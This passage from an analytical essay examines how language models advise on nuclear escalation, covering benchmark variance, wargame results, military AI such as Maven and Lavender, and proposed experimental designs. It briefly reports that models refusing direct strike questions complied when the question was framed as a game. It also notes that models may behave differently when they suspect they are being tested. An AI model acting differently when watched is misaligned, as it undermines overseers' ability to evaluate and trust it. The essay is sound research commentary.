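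The researchers used a score that runs from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To interpret the scores, they first altered a set of ordinary answers. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging the sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

All five models' answers varied far more than synonyms or rearranged sentences could explain. One pair of GPT-4's answers scored 0.73. In one, it recommended holding talks through the United Nations and withdrawing a destroyer for repairs. In the other, it recommended setting up a hotline to the other side, spending $200 million to speed up automated defenses, and letting sailors use non-lethal force. The score doesn't show how much such differences matter, since both answers favor diplomacy and a president might see them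 as variations on one plan. The benchmark's count of prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers is easier to interpret.

Part of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. When Shrivastava and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.2, the answers varied less but still differed in meaning. They then set it to 0 and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For three of the four models in this test, the answers varied about as much as at 0.2. Officials in a crisis won't all phrase a question the same way, so turning down the randomness would not give them all the same advice.

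Elbaum and Panter lowered the temperature to make a model less aggressive. In their repeat of Rivera and colleagues' game, reducing it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent, nearly as much as their prompt about de-escalation. Asking the model to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28 percent, and giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent.

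They conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature, but one small model and ten games per setting are weak evidence for that conclusion. Without the changes, the model's eight nations took about six nuclear actions in ten games, so the drop to zero with the de-escalation prompt involves very few events. Lowering the temperature could also increase escalation with a different model, because it makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is cautious.

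### From single decisions to whole games

The benchmark's 8 to 23 percent is far below the 95 percent of Payne's games that crossed his threshold for nuclear use. One reason for the gap is that the benchmark's figure is a share of answers while Payne's is a share of games, and each game gave the models many chances to choose a nuclear move.

Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two choices per turn, which makes about 31.3 choices per game. If each choice has an independent chance p of being nuclear, the share of games with at least one nuclear choice is

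1 − (1 − p)^31.3.

| Benchmark figure | Chance per choice | Games with at least one such choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear threat or use, lowest model | 8% | 93% |
| Nuclear threat or use, highest model | 23% | over 99.9% |
| Nuclear use alone, highest model | 1.93% | 46% |

A modest rate per decision is therefore enough to put a nuclear threat into almost every game. But Payne's 95 percent is meant to measure nuclear use, so the fairer comparison is with the last row, which is well below 95 percent. For 95 percent of games to include nuclear use, models would have to choose it in about 9 percent of decisions, nearly five times the highest rate in the benchmark.

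Payne's players chose nuclear moves more often. At least 268 of their 658 choices, or 41 percent, were at the nuclear level, although this count includes announcements that nuclear weapons were under consideration, which the benchmark might not count as threats. Repetition explains part of the gap, and differences in the models and the situations they faced probably explain the rest.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that choices are independent. One nuclear threat may provoke another, while in a calm game both sides may hold back for 40 turns, as GPT-5.2 did against itself. When nuclear choices cluster like this, more games contain none. In the extreme case, every choice would be nuclear in 8 percent of games and none would be in the rest. Game length matters less. At 8 percent per choice, the calculation gives an 84 percent chance of at least one nuclear choice in 11 turns, the average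 length of Payne's games with a deadline, and a 97 percent chance in 22 turns, the average without one. The calculation also assumes that the benchmark's scenarios resemble typical moments in Payne's games, which nobody has checked.

### Precise answers to a particular question

The benchmark has almost 30,000 escalation answers per model, but the researchers rightly treat the 76 scenarios as the real sample, because asking a question again doesn't show how the model would answer a different one. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on a rate of 15 percent would be about 0.4 percentage points. But if a model's rate had a standard deviation of 20 points across scenarios, the margin would be four or five points, however often they repeated each prompt.

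Writing more scenarios would shrink that margin but, as with Payne's games, would not reduce any bias they all share. Every prompt was in English, the same two people wrote all the scenarios, and the escalation menu offered one option for holding back and four for escalating.

GPT-5.2's recommendations depended heavily on the question. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers in the benchmark, but launched in every English run of the oranium game, including those in which Alpha had already won. That difference is too large to be due to chance. The benchmark concerns real countries, some of which would face retaliation, while the oranium game is a board game in which launching carries no penalty and the model is instructed to win. We can't infer from either result what GPT-5.2 would recommend in a real crisis.

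A model may also answer differently because the crisis is invented. The language study reports that several models refused when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question was framed as a move in an academic game. A model that suspects it is being tested may therefore act differently outside the test, and repeating the test won't reveal the difference.

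### Are models more aggressive than people?

Without a human comparison, it is hard to say whether recommending nuclear threats 15 percent of the time is a lot. Lamparth and colleagues made the main attempt at one in 2024, comparing models with national security experts in a US–China crisis game. The models simulated the responses of whole teams.

The people and the models took broadly similar approaches overall but differed significantly in individual actions. Lamparth and colleagues write only that the models' responses can be more aggressive. Payne's summary of their results is less cautious. The differences depended partly on the model and on whether it simulated a discussion before deciding. Those discussions were poor, and the simulated players hardly ever disagreed. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results, so the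 models were a bad substitute for a cabinet whose members hold different views.

The crisis included no nuclear options, and later studies have not filled that gap. Shrivastava and colleagues reused the scenario with models alone. The language study has no human participants, and collecting expert answers to the benchmark's scenarios remains future work. The best comparison with experts therefore involves models more than two years old.

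A human baseline would be useful for consistency too. Some experts would probably contradict themselves if they answered the same question five times. None of these studies measured how often experts do this, so we don't know whether a human adviser would do better than the models' 43 percent.

### Taking the model's advice

Suppose Norland's staff ask a model how to respond to Estmark's landing craft. If they ask once, they see only one of several answers it might have given, and they can't tell what the others were, however confident that one sounds. The staff could ask repeatedly, in different words, and show the president the full range of answers. They would then notice if the advice was unstable, but not if it was consistently bad.

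An AI's good record may not be much reassurance. In Tao's launch experiment, many participants followed the AI after it had done well in four crises. A model that gives its usual answer 84.5 percent of the time will do so four times in a row about half the time, and such a run doesn't make an unusual fifth answer any less likely.

The people who write the model's standing instructions also influence its advice. Elbaum and Panter did so with fewer than 50 words about de-escalation, and the language study's researchers did so with an instruction to reason in English. A deployed system would have its own instructions, documents and software, so the benchmark's researchers recommend testing each complete system separately. Norland's president might never see the system's instructions, even if they affected the recommendation more than the choice of model did.

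## AI in military use today

Armed forces already rely on automated and AI-enabled systems, so researchers could in principle observe how real officers and leaders behave when they use them. Nuclear command would be the most useful area to study, but little about it is public. Horowitz notes that militaries have automated parts of it since the 1960s, without machine learning. Observers disagree about how far AI has since spread into nuclear command. Scharre and Depp describe nuclear AI as a low priority for the Pentagon. Daryl Kimball, however, writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into both nuclear command and conventional forces.

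### Did Perimeter need a human?

People who worked on the Soviet Perimeter system contradict one another about how automatic it was.

The most alarming account of the system, Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), draws on interviews with Russians who designed and operated it. In a crisis, the general staff would switch it on by sending part of the missiles' unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow. If the station then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the general staff, it would transmit a launch order to special rockets. The rockets would broadcast the order as they flew over the missile fields, and the missiles would fire without any action by their crews. A small team had to carry out some mechanical steps, but Blair called the rest "totally automated".

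In Pentagon-commissioned interviews published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), two Soviet insiders disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had a system that could launch its missiles automatically. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 1992 that the system was in place but switched on only in a crisis, and that there was "no need for anyone to push a button". Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his staff had designed the system, told Hines that the automatic trigger was never built. He said the head of the general staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. The more familiar version, in which a junior official in a bunker decides whether to launch, also appears in a KPBS (2009) radio interview.

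Blair's best physical evidence is a test in November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair says the first carried the order that launched the second. If so, the rockets worked, but the test can't show whether sensors or an officer would have started the sequence in a real war. Surikov denied only that the trigger existed, so his account fits the test and the bunker version but not Korobushin's account. Both interview records are summaries written from notes, and Korobushin's switches from "we have a system in place" to what "would have" triggered it.

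Surikov also said that well-informed Soviet leaders did not believe their forces could absorb an American attack and respond effectively. This fits Horowitz's prediction that states unsure of their second strike will be drawn to automation. If the general staff did reject the trigger, that fits his claim that militaries dislike giving up control. Horowitz knew about Perimeter when he made both arguments, so the system illustrates them without testing them.

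### Seven promises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control over nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects their statements and includes none from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Date | What humans will control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
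| Britain and France | August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| China | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | 2024 | Endorsed a summit document with the British and French wording |

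The word "informing" seems to cover early warning and intelligence, where AI is most likely to be used. The Chinese and Indian statements mention only decisions. None of the seven states has said how much software may influence the human who decides. A president with five minutes to decide and one machine-written recommendation would satisfy every one of these promises, and arguably so would a junior officer in Perimeter's bunker. The states have not agreed on definitions and are not discussing how to enforce the principle. The promises are therefore evidence of what governments want others to believe, but only weak evidence of how their systems work.

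### Maven in the war against Iran

Much more is known about AI in conventional war. The United States used the Maven Smart System, targeting software built by Palantir, in the war against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains the process. Software labels possible targets in satellite images and drone video. An officer selects one, and Maven ranks the available aircraft or missiles by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer then orders the attack from the same screen. Anthropic's language model, Claude, has helped users search documents and analyze intelligence.

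American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. It is hard to establish how much Maven contributed. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes the American commander describing the early campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The two comparisons may measure different things. Planners could also have prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, in which case the total is weak evidence of how fast anyone worked that day.

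CSIS also cites an exercise series in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 targeting team of more than 2,000. However, this compares an exercise with a war two decades earlier. Maven also replaced eight or nine separate systems with one. Its founding director said that staff had previously spent 97 percent of their time gathering data, so connecting databases, even without AI, might have produced much of the gain.

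On the first day, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. Reported deaths range from 156 to at least 175. American officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible, but O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps had not recorded the change. Klare reports a preliminary military assessment that the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology, and sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed.

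These explanations overlap, because software that relies on an outdated map repeats a human mistake. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Such accuracy scores would miss errors caused by an outdated map, because software could recognize a building perfectly and still lack the information that it had become a school.

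One strike also cannot show that AI made such errors more common. Crootof (2026) recalls earlier American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. A fair comparison would need the number of mistaken strikes per thousand targets with and without Maven, which the Pentagon has not published. Even with a lower error rate, total mistakes could rise if Maven increases the number of strikes. If strikes double, the error rate must fall by half to keep the total from rising, and if they increase tenfold, it must fall by 90 percent.

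### Review times in Gaza, camouflage in Ukraine

Israel's army has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and its partner Local Call reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that people often spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender suggested, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said an internal check had found that the system was right about 90 percent of the time. The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

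Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. They argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. But the Brennan Center cites media investigations that found the army had not sufficiently corroborated AI-recommended targets. Practice may have varied between units and over time, and a quick final approval could have followed a longer review by someone else. Outsiders would need the system's logs to find out.

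Even reliable data on review times would not show whether officers trusted Lavender too much. A commander who knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong and approves strikes anyway has judged the software's accuracy correctly and accepted the errors, so he does not have automation bias as defined here. The experiments on trust in targeting advice can't detect this choice, because commanders make it when they write the rules.

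Both sides in Ukraine use AI to process data and select targets, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Kahn and colleagues name three Ukrainian systems, Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, that combine battlefield sensor data and recommend actions. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is one developer's estimate, but it is consistent with Edward Geist's argument that AI may help the side that is hiding. Small drones would have even more difficulty reaching missile trucks far behind the front, although a state hunting the trucks would also have satellites.

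### India and Pakistan, May 2025

Iran, Ukraine and Hamas have no nuclear weapons. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is closer to the crises that deterrence theory describes, because either side could have answered a nuclear attack in kind. India struck deep inside Pakistan, and both countries used large numbers of drones. One Indian strike hit Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters of the organization that guards Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls those weapons, but the defense minister then denied that one had been scheduled. A ceasefire followed the same day.

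AI seems to have had a supporting role. India's government credited Akashteer, an automated air-defense network, with helping to stop Pakistani drones and missiles, and Indian officers later said the army had used AI software to analyze intelligence. These are India's claims about its own equipment, and they don't show whether AI influenced any decision to escalate or stop. The use of drones doesn't show that AI was involved, since people can fly them remotely.

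Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear-related sites, then adds that "India launched such an attack" in 2025. He gives no source, and "such an attack" might mean one that used AI or just one on a nuclear-related site. India's strike on Nur Khan would fit the second meaning even if it didn't use AI.

Supporters of either reading of the stability–instability paradox could cite this crisis as evidence. The fighting stayed below the nuclear level, as the red-line reading predicts, while Pakistan's announcement looks like an attempt to exploit the risk of escalation, as the brinkmanship reading predicts. The nearest comparison is February 2019, when the same two countries traded airstrikes with far less use of drones and the crisis also ended within days. But India hit many more targets in 2025, so comparing even two crises this similar can't isolate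 the effect of new technology.

### What secrecy hides

These wars show that militaries will adopt AI quickly, that it can speed up targeting and that serious errors still occur. They provide much less evidence about how leaders behave when a mistake could bring nuclear retaliation. An officer who approves a target in Iran after a brief look might take much longer over a Chinese command post, or might feel even more pressed for time.

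Governments also control most of the evidence. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 but did not say publicly until 2024 that Maven had helped identify the targets of particular strikes, according to Airwars, which tracks civilian harm. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran. CSIS's description relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents, which readers can't check, and Palantir has a product to sell. Leaks are biased the other way, toward failures, because reporters investigate a bombed school much more often than a strike that an officer correctly canceled.

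Military researchers with security clearances can see more than outside researchers, and some may already know Maven's error rate. But a classified study can't settle a public dispute if other researchers can't examine its data or methods, especially when the agency that wrote it also runs the program. These military researchers are also likely to know far more about their own side's software than about what an opponent believes, and deterrence depends on both. Unless rival states share incident reports, each will have, at best, only its own side's records.

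Classified assessments can also be wrong. In 1995, Hines and colleagues completed a study based on interviews with Soviet officials, and it became public in 2009. The archive that released it titled its announcement *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Its publication did not resolve the argument about Perimeter, because the study contains both Korobushin's account and Surikov's.

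### The conventional route to nuclear war

Militaries use AI mostly outside their nuclear forces, and these non-nuclear uses may affect nuclear risk the most. SIPRI researchers worry that AI could shorten decision times, threaten missile forces, and give leaders opaque recommendations that push them toward acting. The danger is greatest where conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, as with Estmark's coastal radar.

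Klare's figures for the war in Iran include more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, about 15 percent of the total. In a war against a nuclear-armed state, this category is the most likely to contain sites with a nuclear role. A database that failed to record that a building had become a school could also fail to record that a radar had joined a nuclear warning network.

Horowitz argues that a faster war might not surprise nuclear-armed states or change their decisions much, because they have long planned for rapid conventional defeat. He accepts that shared command systems weaken this argument.

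In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with drones it had smuggled into Russia, hitting aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. It said that some drones used AI to continue along planned routes after losing their signal. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so an AI-assisted attack on nuclear-capable forces does not always lead to nuclear escalation. But Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up the raid. A state with fewer places to hide its weapons, facing a nuclear-armed enemy, might have reacted differently.

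Outsiders could look for signs of danger that appear before nuclear weapons are used. Satellite images can sometimes show missile trucks leaving their garrisons or submarines leaving port, and governments occasionally announce changes in alert levels. If Estmark dispersed its trucks whenever Norland fielded better targeting software, but not when Norland bought additional ordinary missiles, the software would be the more likely cause. But Norland would probably buy both at once, which would make their effects hard to separate.

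## Research designs that could test the theories

As long as governments keep their nuclear systems secret, most new evidence about AI and deterrence will have to come from studies that researchers design. So far, most wargames with human teams have not included AI advisers, and most studies of AI advice have tested people deciding alone. Goldblum and Reddie wrote in 2023 that measuring the escalation risk of decision-support software requires running wargames with and without it, and Rautenbach argued the same in 2025.

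### One claim, from wording to result

To test whether AI advice makes leaders in a nuclear crisis more likely to escalate, researchers first have to decide what counts as escalation, because the definition can change the result. Payne's 95 percent figure, for example, may include games in which a model only threatened a nuclear attack. One design would count a game as escalation only if the team orders a nuclear weapon fired at a target, and would record threats and alerts separately.

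Presidents normally have advisers, so a test of the claim also has to examine whether AI advice leads to more nuclear use than human advice does. The researchers randomly give each team an AI adviser, a human adviser or no adviser. They include teams with no adviser to see whether advice of any kind matters.

Each team plays Norland's cabinet in the island crisis. In the last round, satellites detect activity at Estmark's missile bases. Estmark is preparing to attack in half of the games, chosen at random, and the adviser tells the team whether an attack is likely. Human and AI advisers use the same written assessments, so the two groups differ only in who the players think is advising them. (Whether a real AI would give different advice from a human is a separate question, which tests of language models can address.)

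The researchers also vary the adviser's accuracy, which teams learn from practice alarms. The adviser is right 90 percent of the time for some teams and 60 percent for others. If both groups follow its advice equally often, their trust doesn't depend on its accuracy. The researchers also give some teams ten minutes to decide and others an hour.

With this setup, half of the assessments are alarming and half are reassuring, whatever the adviser's accuracy. Suppose AI advice raises nuclear use from 20 to 35 percent when it is alarming and lowers it from 20 to 5 percent when it is reassuring. The advice then strongly influences teams, but nuclear use stays at 20 percent overall. Researchers who tested only alarming advice would wrongly conclude that AI advice generally makes teams escalate.

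Before the first game, the researchers publish their prediction and their method of analysis, a practice called preregistration. They predict nuclear use in 20 percent of games with a human adviser and 35 percent with an AI adviser. Publishing this in advance prevents them from measuring six outcomes and then emphasizing whichever one produced a significant difference. The third group helps them interpret the result:

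| No adviser | Human adviser | AI adviser | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 35% | AI advice makes teams escalate |
| 20% | 35% | 35% | Advice makes teams escalate, whoever gives it |
| 35% | 20% | 35% | Human advisers restrain teams and AI advisers don't |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | Neither adviser has an effect this large |

In the third case, AI advice does not raise the rate of nuclear use compared with having no adviser, but replacing human advisers with AI would still raise it by 15 percentage points.

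The researchers also have to choose how impressive to make the AI. In a similar position, Schneider and colleagues gave their teams an unrealistically powerful hacking tool. If even that tool had made no difference, weaker ones probably wouldn't have either. If players believed their AI adviser was the best in the world, a negative result would likewise be more informative, but a positive result might not apply to ordinary software.

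### Why the experiment needs 272 games

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect if it exists (this chance is called power) and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of games they need in each group is then roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.35 − 0.20)² ≈ 136.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference the researchers hope to detect. Comparing the two kinds of adviser therefore takes 272 games, or 1,360 players if each team has five. With the third group, the total is 408 games and 2,040 players. The researchers count games rather than players because the five people on a team make one decision together.

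Smaller effects require far more games:

| Nuclear use with human adviser | Nuclear use with AI adviser | Games per group | Players in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 136 | 1,360 |
| 20% | 30% | about 290 | about 2,900 |
| 20% | 25% | about 1,090 | about 10,900 |
| 9% | 18% | about 220 | about 2,200 |

The last row starts from the rate that Schneider and colleagues observed in the more intense of their two crises. In that crisis, 21 percent of the teams that had only the secret way into the enemy's network used nuclear weapons. So did 11 percent of the teams that also had a vulnerability, but none of the other teams did. No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis, so a starting rate of 20 percent requires a very frightening scenario.

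Researchers would need to interpret a negative result just as carefully. If each group used nuclear weapons in 20 percent of its 136 games, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9.5 percentage points. The researchers could reject their prediction of a 15-point rise, but they could not rule out a 5-point rise. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 490 games per group. Testing whether time pressure changes the AI's effect would also require more games, because detecting a 15-point change in an effect takes roughly four times as many games as detecting a 15-point effect.

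Schneider and colleagues ran 115 games in two years. At that rate, running all three groups would take about seven years. Analytic wargames are also expensive, typically costing the US government hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars each, and the best players are often too busy to attend, according to CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*.

### Cheaper games and what they give up

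*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-way trade-off between realism, engaging play and results that researchers can analyze. Giving players more options, for example, makes a game more realistic but increases the number of games researchers need to run.

One solution is to use a simpler game. People played the online game SIGNAL 426 times, more than enough for two groups of 136 games, but it didn't include cabinet discussions. Players may also add their own assumptions to a simpler game. Reddie and colleagues found that SIGNAL players treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although neither was labeled on the board.

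Another solution is repeated measures, in which each team plays under more than one condition. Suppose 15 percent of teams would use nuclear weapons whichever adviser they had, 20 percent only with the AI and 5 percent only with the human. The overall rates are again 35 percent with the AI and 20 percent with the human, but about 85 teams playing twice would now be enough, or 425 players instead of 1,360. The drawback is that the second crisis no longer surprises the players. Those who regret a launch may hold back the next time, and others may repeat their first decision to seem consistent.

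The order of the rounds also matters, because groups may change their decisions with practice. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which each group went through the same simulated crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, the second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption, and the third kept these and added AI-based warnings about possible bias. Because every group followed this order, a change in the third round could have come from either the warnings or practice. Half the groups could have played the last two rounds in reverse order to help separate these effects.

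Researchers can also pool games from several places. Ten institutes running 28 games each would produce 280. Schneider and colleagues pooled twelve sittings from places including Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each institute should randomly assign its own teams, so that an unusually hawkish group of officers at one institute doesn't all end up with the AI. Pooling also requires every institute to use the same script, and a crisis written for players in ten countries may not feel realistic to any of them. Schneider and colleagues' script had no live opponent, and what a team did in the first crisis had no effect on the second. Reddie and colleagues warn that this can make players less engaged.

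### Three studies of language models

Language models can play hundreds of games in hours, so sample size is a much smaller problem. League and Dawson propose three studies, ranked by priority, to find out why models escalate.

The first design would use a single version of one model in one scenario. It would vary whether the game sets the players' goals and whether players pick moves from a menu or describe them freely, two features that League and Dawson couldn't separate in their own runs. They estimate that this would take a few hundred games. With 300 games, each of the four combinations would get 75. Comparing the two settings of either feature would then put 150 games on each side, enough to detect a rise from 20 to 35 percent.

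If the goals matter most, as League and Dawson suspect, the earlier studies mostly measured the effects of their own rules. If the menu of options matters most, researchers should be more skeptical of multiple-choice tests. If neither matters, the model or its training text still might not be responsible, because Payne's games also rewarded escalation with territory and sometimes had deadlines. A study of one model also can't show how different training text would have changed its behavior.

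The second study would test when a model reasons about a crisis and when it recites history. Researchers would start with a historical case and change it step by step until the model stopped repeating what happened. For the Cuban Missile Crisis, they might give the Soviet Union the larger arsenal, then take away most of the American navy. A model that still recommended a naval blockade would probably be reciting. The changes have to make the historical choice a bad one, because otherwise a model that reasoned well might also give the same answer every time. League and Dawson also want to vary how much information the model gets about the simulated world, because they expect more detail to encourage new ideas. This study could show whether a model's advice is likely to be useful in a crisis unlike any in its training text.

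The third design would repeat the first two with many models to find out whether the results apply to language models in general or only to the ones tested. If they apply only to particular models, researchers would have to start again with each release. This design would need the most computing power, and the models would preferably be stored locally so that a company couldn't update them partway through. But the most advanced models may be available only through their developers, and those may be the ones governments use. League and Dawson would treat the difference between local and commercial models as a separate research question.

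None of the three would show how a president responds to a model's advice. But designers of games with human players could use the results to learn what kind of advice to expect from a model and which features of a game produce it.

### Matching designs to gaps

| Design | Gap it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Teams of people with AI advisers | How a group uses AI advice | No real stakes |
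| Live opponents who record their plans in advance | Whether a threat changed anyone's mind | Needs twice as many players |
| One scenario for experts, the public and models | Whether results carry over between groups | Heads of government still missing |
| Comparison with game-theoretic solutions | Whether a decision was a mistake | Real leaders' values unknown |
| Joint studies by opponents | Disputes over what a result means | Rivals must agree on a test |
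| Archives of past games | How senior officials played | Little or no AI |
| Incident reports | Lack of data from real systems | Governments choose what to report |

If a live opponent replaced the script, researchers could have Estmark's players write down their next move before hearing Norland's threat, then check whether they change it. That would give direct evidence of intent, which historians of deterrence have argued about for decades. *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) describes a related method that analyzes SIGNAL's move-by-move records to detect attempts at deterrence and determine whether they succeeded.

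An AI could also play Estmark, which would save the cost of a second team. But the National Security Institute found in its Arctic game that an AI adversary sometimes behaved too rationally and underrepresented leaders' psychology and their regimes' incentives. An experiment with such an opponent might miss the miscalculations that make real crises dangerous.

The SIGNAL project also shows how researchers could compare groups. According to Reinhardt and colleagues, it put the same question to elite players in a tabletop exercise, experts playing a board game, anyone who signed up online, and survey respondents. Researchers could study AI advice the same way and add language models as another group. If AI advice raised nuclear use by about the same amount among experts and the public, researchers could run the largest experiments with ordinary people. If it didn't, they would know which results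 not to apply to experts.

Game theory can provide correct answers, which most crisis games lack. In the brinkmanship model, for instance, a player should yield once the chance that Norland carries out its threat exceeds about 1 percent. A researcher could tell players that the chance is 2 percent and count how many stand firm with and without AI advice. Standing firm would be a mistake under the game's scoring, though it might not be for a real leader who cared more about the island. League and Dawson suggest this kind of comparison for language models, while Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues propose using data from wargames to test and calibrate the formal models.

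Joint studies by researchers who disagree, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration, would help prevent conflicting interpretations of the same result. Members of the SIGNAL team, for example, have described their result on low-yield weapons in conflicting ways. The team took its question from a dispute between the scholars Vipin Narang and Austin Long. If Narang and Long had agreed beforehand on what would count as support, the result would have been harder to interpret in conflicting ways. League and Dawson could invite Payne, Panda and Reddie to write down what each expects from the first of the proposed studies.

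Archives already contain games that very senior officials played. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that members of Lyndon Johnson's cabinet took part in the Sigma games of 1964, which correctly predicted that gradual military pressure would not defeat the Viet Cong. The officials advocated the same policies anyway, which suggests that leaders may not learn from wargames. But the example is weak evidence of how often the games are right, because people remember the successful predictions. A fairer study would score every archived game from a given period, using scorers who didn't know what had happened afterward.

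Researchers can also reanalyze newer games, such as Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game*, the hacking game with 580 players, which is held in Hoover's archive. The archive also lists a follow-up series, Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game*, which ran from 2021 to 2023 and varied how early-warning networks were built, which the first game had kept constant. Data from military games are harder to obtain. CSIS cites a 2023 finding by the US Government Accountability Office that researchers face barriers to accessing them.

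### Agreements that would create data

Real incidents would provide evidence that games cannot. In September 2026, after a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government said the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks, with the next exchange due by November. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They include no verification or enforcement. The Chinese summary, as Lonergan quotes it, mentions continued dialogue and preventing misuse but not the channel.

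American and Chinese security experts have urged both governments to prepare for cases such as an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network. The experts warned that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

If both sides kept records of such incidents, researchers could learn how long an explanation took to arrive and whether the other side believed it. They could then test whether a state can prove an incident was an accident, which Horowitz doubts, and compare the recorded incidents with the accidents in Payne's games.

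The records would be incomplete, because a government might hide its worst failures or report a deliberate act as a malfunction. A rise in reports could mean AI had become more dangerous or that the two sides had become more willing to report incidents. The agreement could reduce this problem by defining which events each side must report. Researchers outside government would also need access to the records, perhaps after a delay, and the announced channel doesn't guarantee that.

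### Who is doing the work

The European Leadership Network, a think tank in London, runs one of the most relevant projects, with funding from the German Federal Foreign Office. It has committed to developing a framework for governments to assess the risks of six emerging technologies, building a prototype digital simulation of nuclear decision-making at the highest level, and campaigning for states to adopt its recommendations. The workshop that Pogrebna and Paul describe was part of the work on the simulation.

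Its participants reported that groups welcomed AI output that confirmed their views and tended to set aside output that didn't. This is a useful hypothesis, but the evidence is participants' accounts of the exercise, and Pogrebna and Paul give no counts of decisions. The 272-game experiment could test it if each team wrote down its estimate of the chance of an attack before seeing the adviser's assessment.

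Perry World House (2026), a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, is starting a project to identify cooperative measures on AI and nuclear risk that China, different US leaders and other nuclear powers might accept. The center expects agreements to stay relevant for years because militaries adopt AI much more slowly than companies develop it. The project's stated purpose is to develop proposals, not run experiments, but measures such as incident reporting could produce data.

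University research is closer to the worked example. According to the European Leadership Network's staff profile *Peter Rautenbach*, Rautenbach is using experimental wargames to study how AI decision support affects people in nuclear crises, as part of a part-time doctorate at the University of Leicester. The Stanton Foundation funded Schneider's maritime games at Stanford. The Hoover Institution describes them as part of a larger set that compares how people from different countries and cultures respond to crises. This could help with the problem that most players so far have been American.

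The American national laboratories have much of the necessary equipment. By 2023, Sandia was developing software to make online experimental wargames quicker to build, along with a game about how NATO members reach consensus in a crisis. League and Dawson, at Livermore, propose that the laboratories, universities, wargaming institutions and AI developers work together, with access to classified information and senior leaders, but they name no funder or start date.

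### The stakes that no design can reproduce

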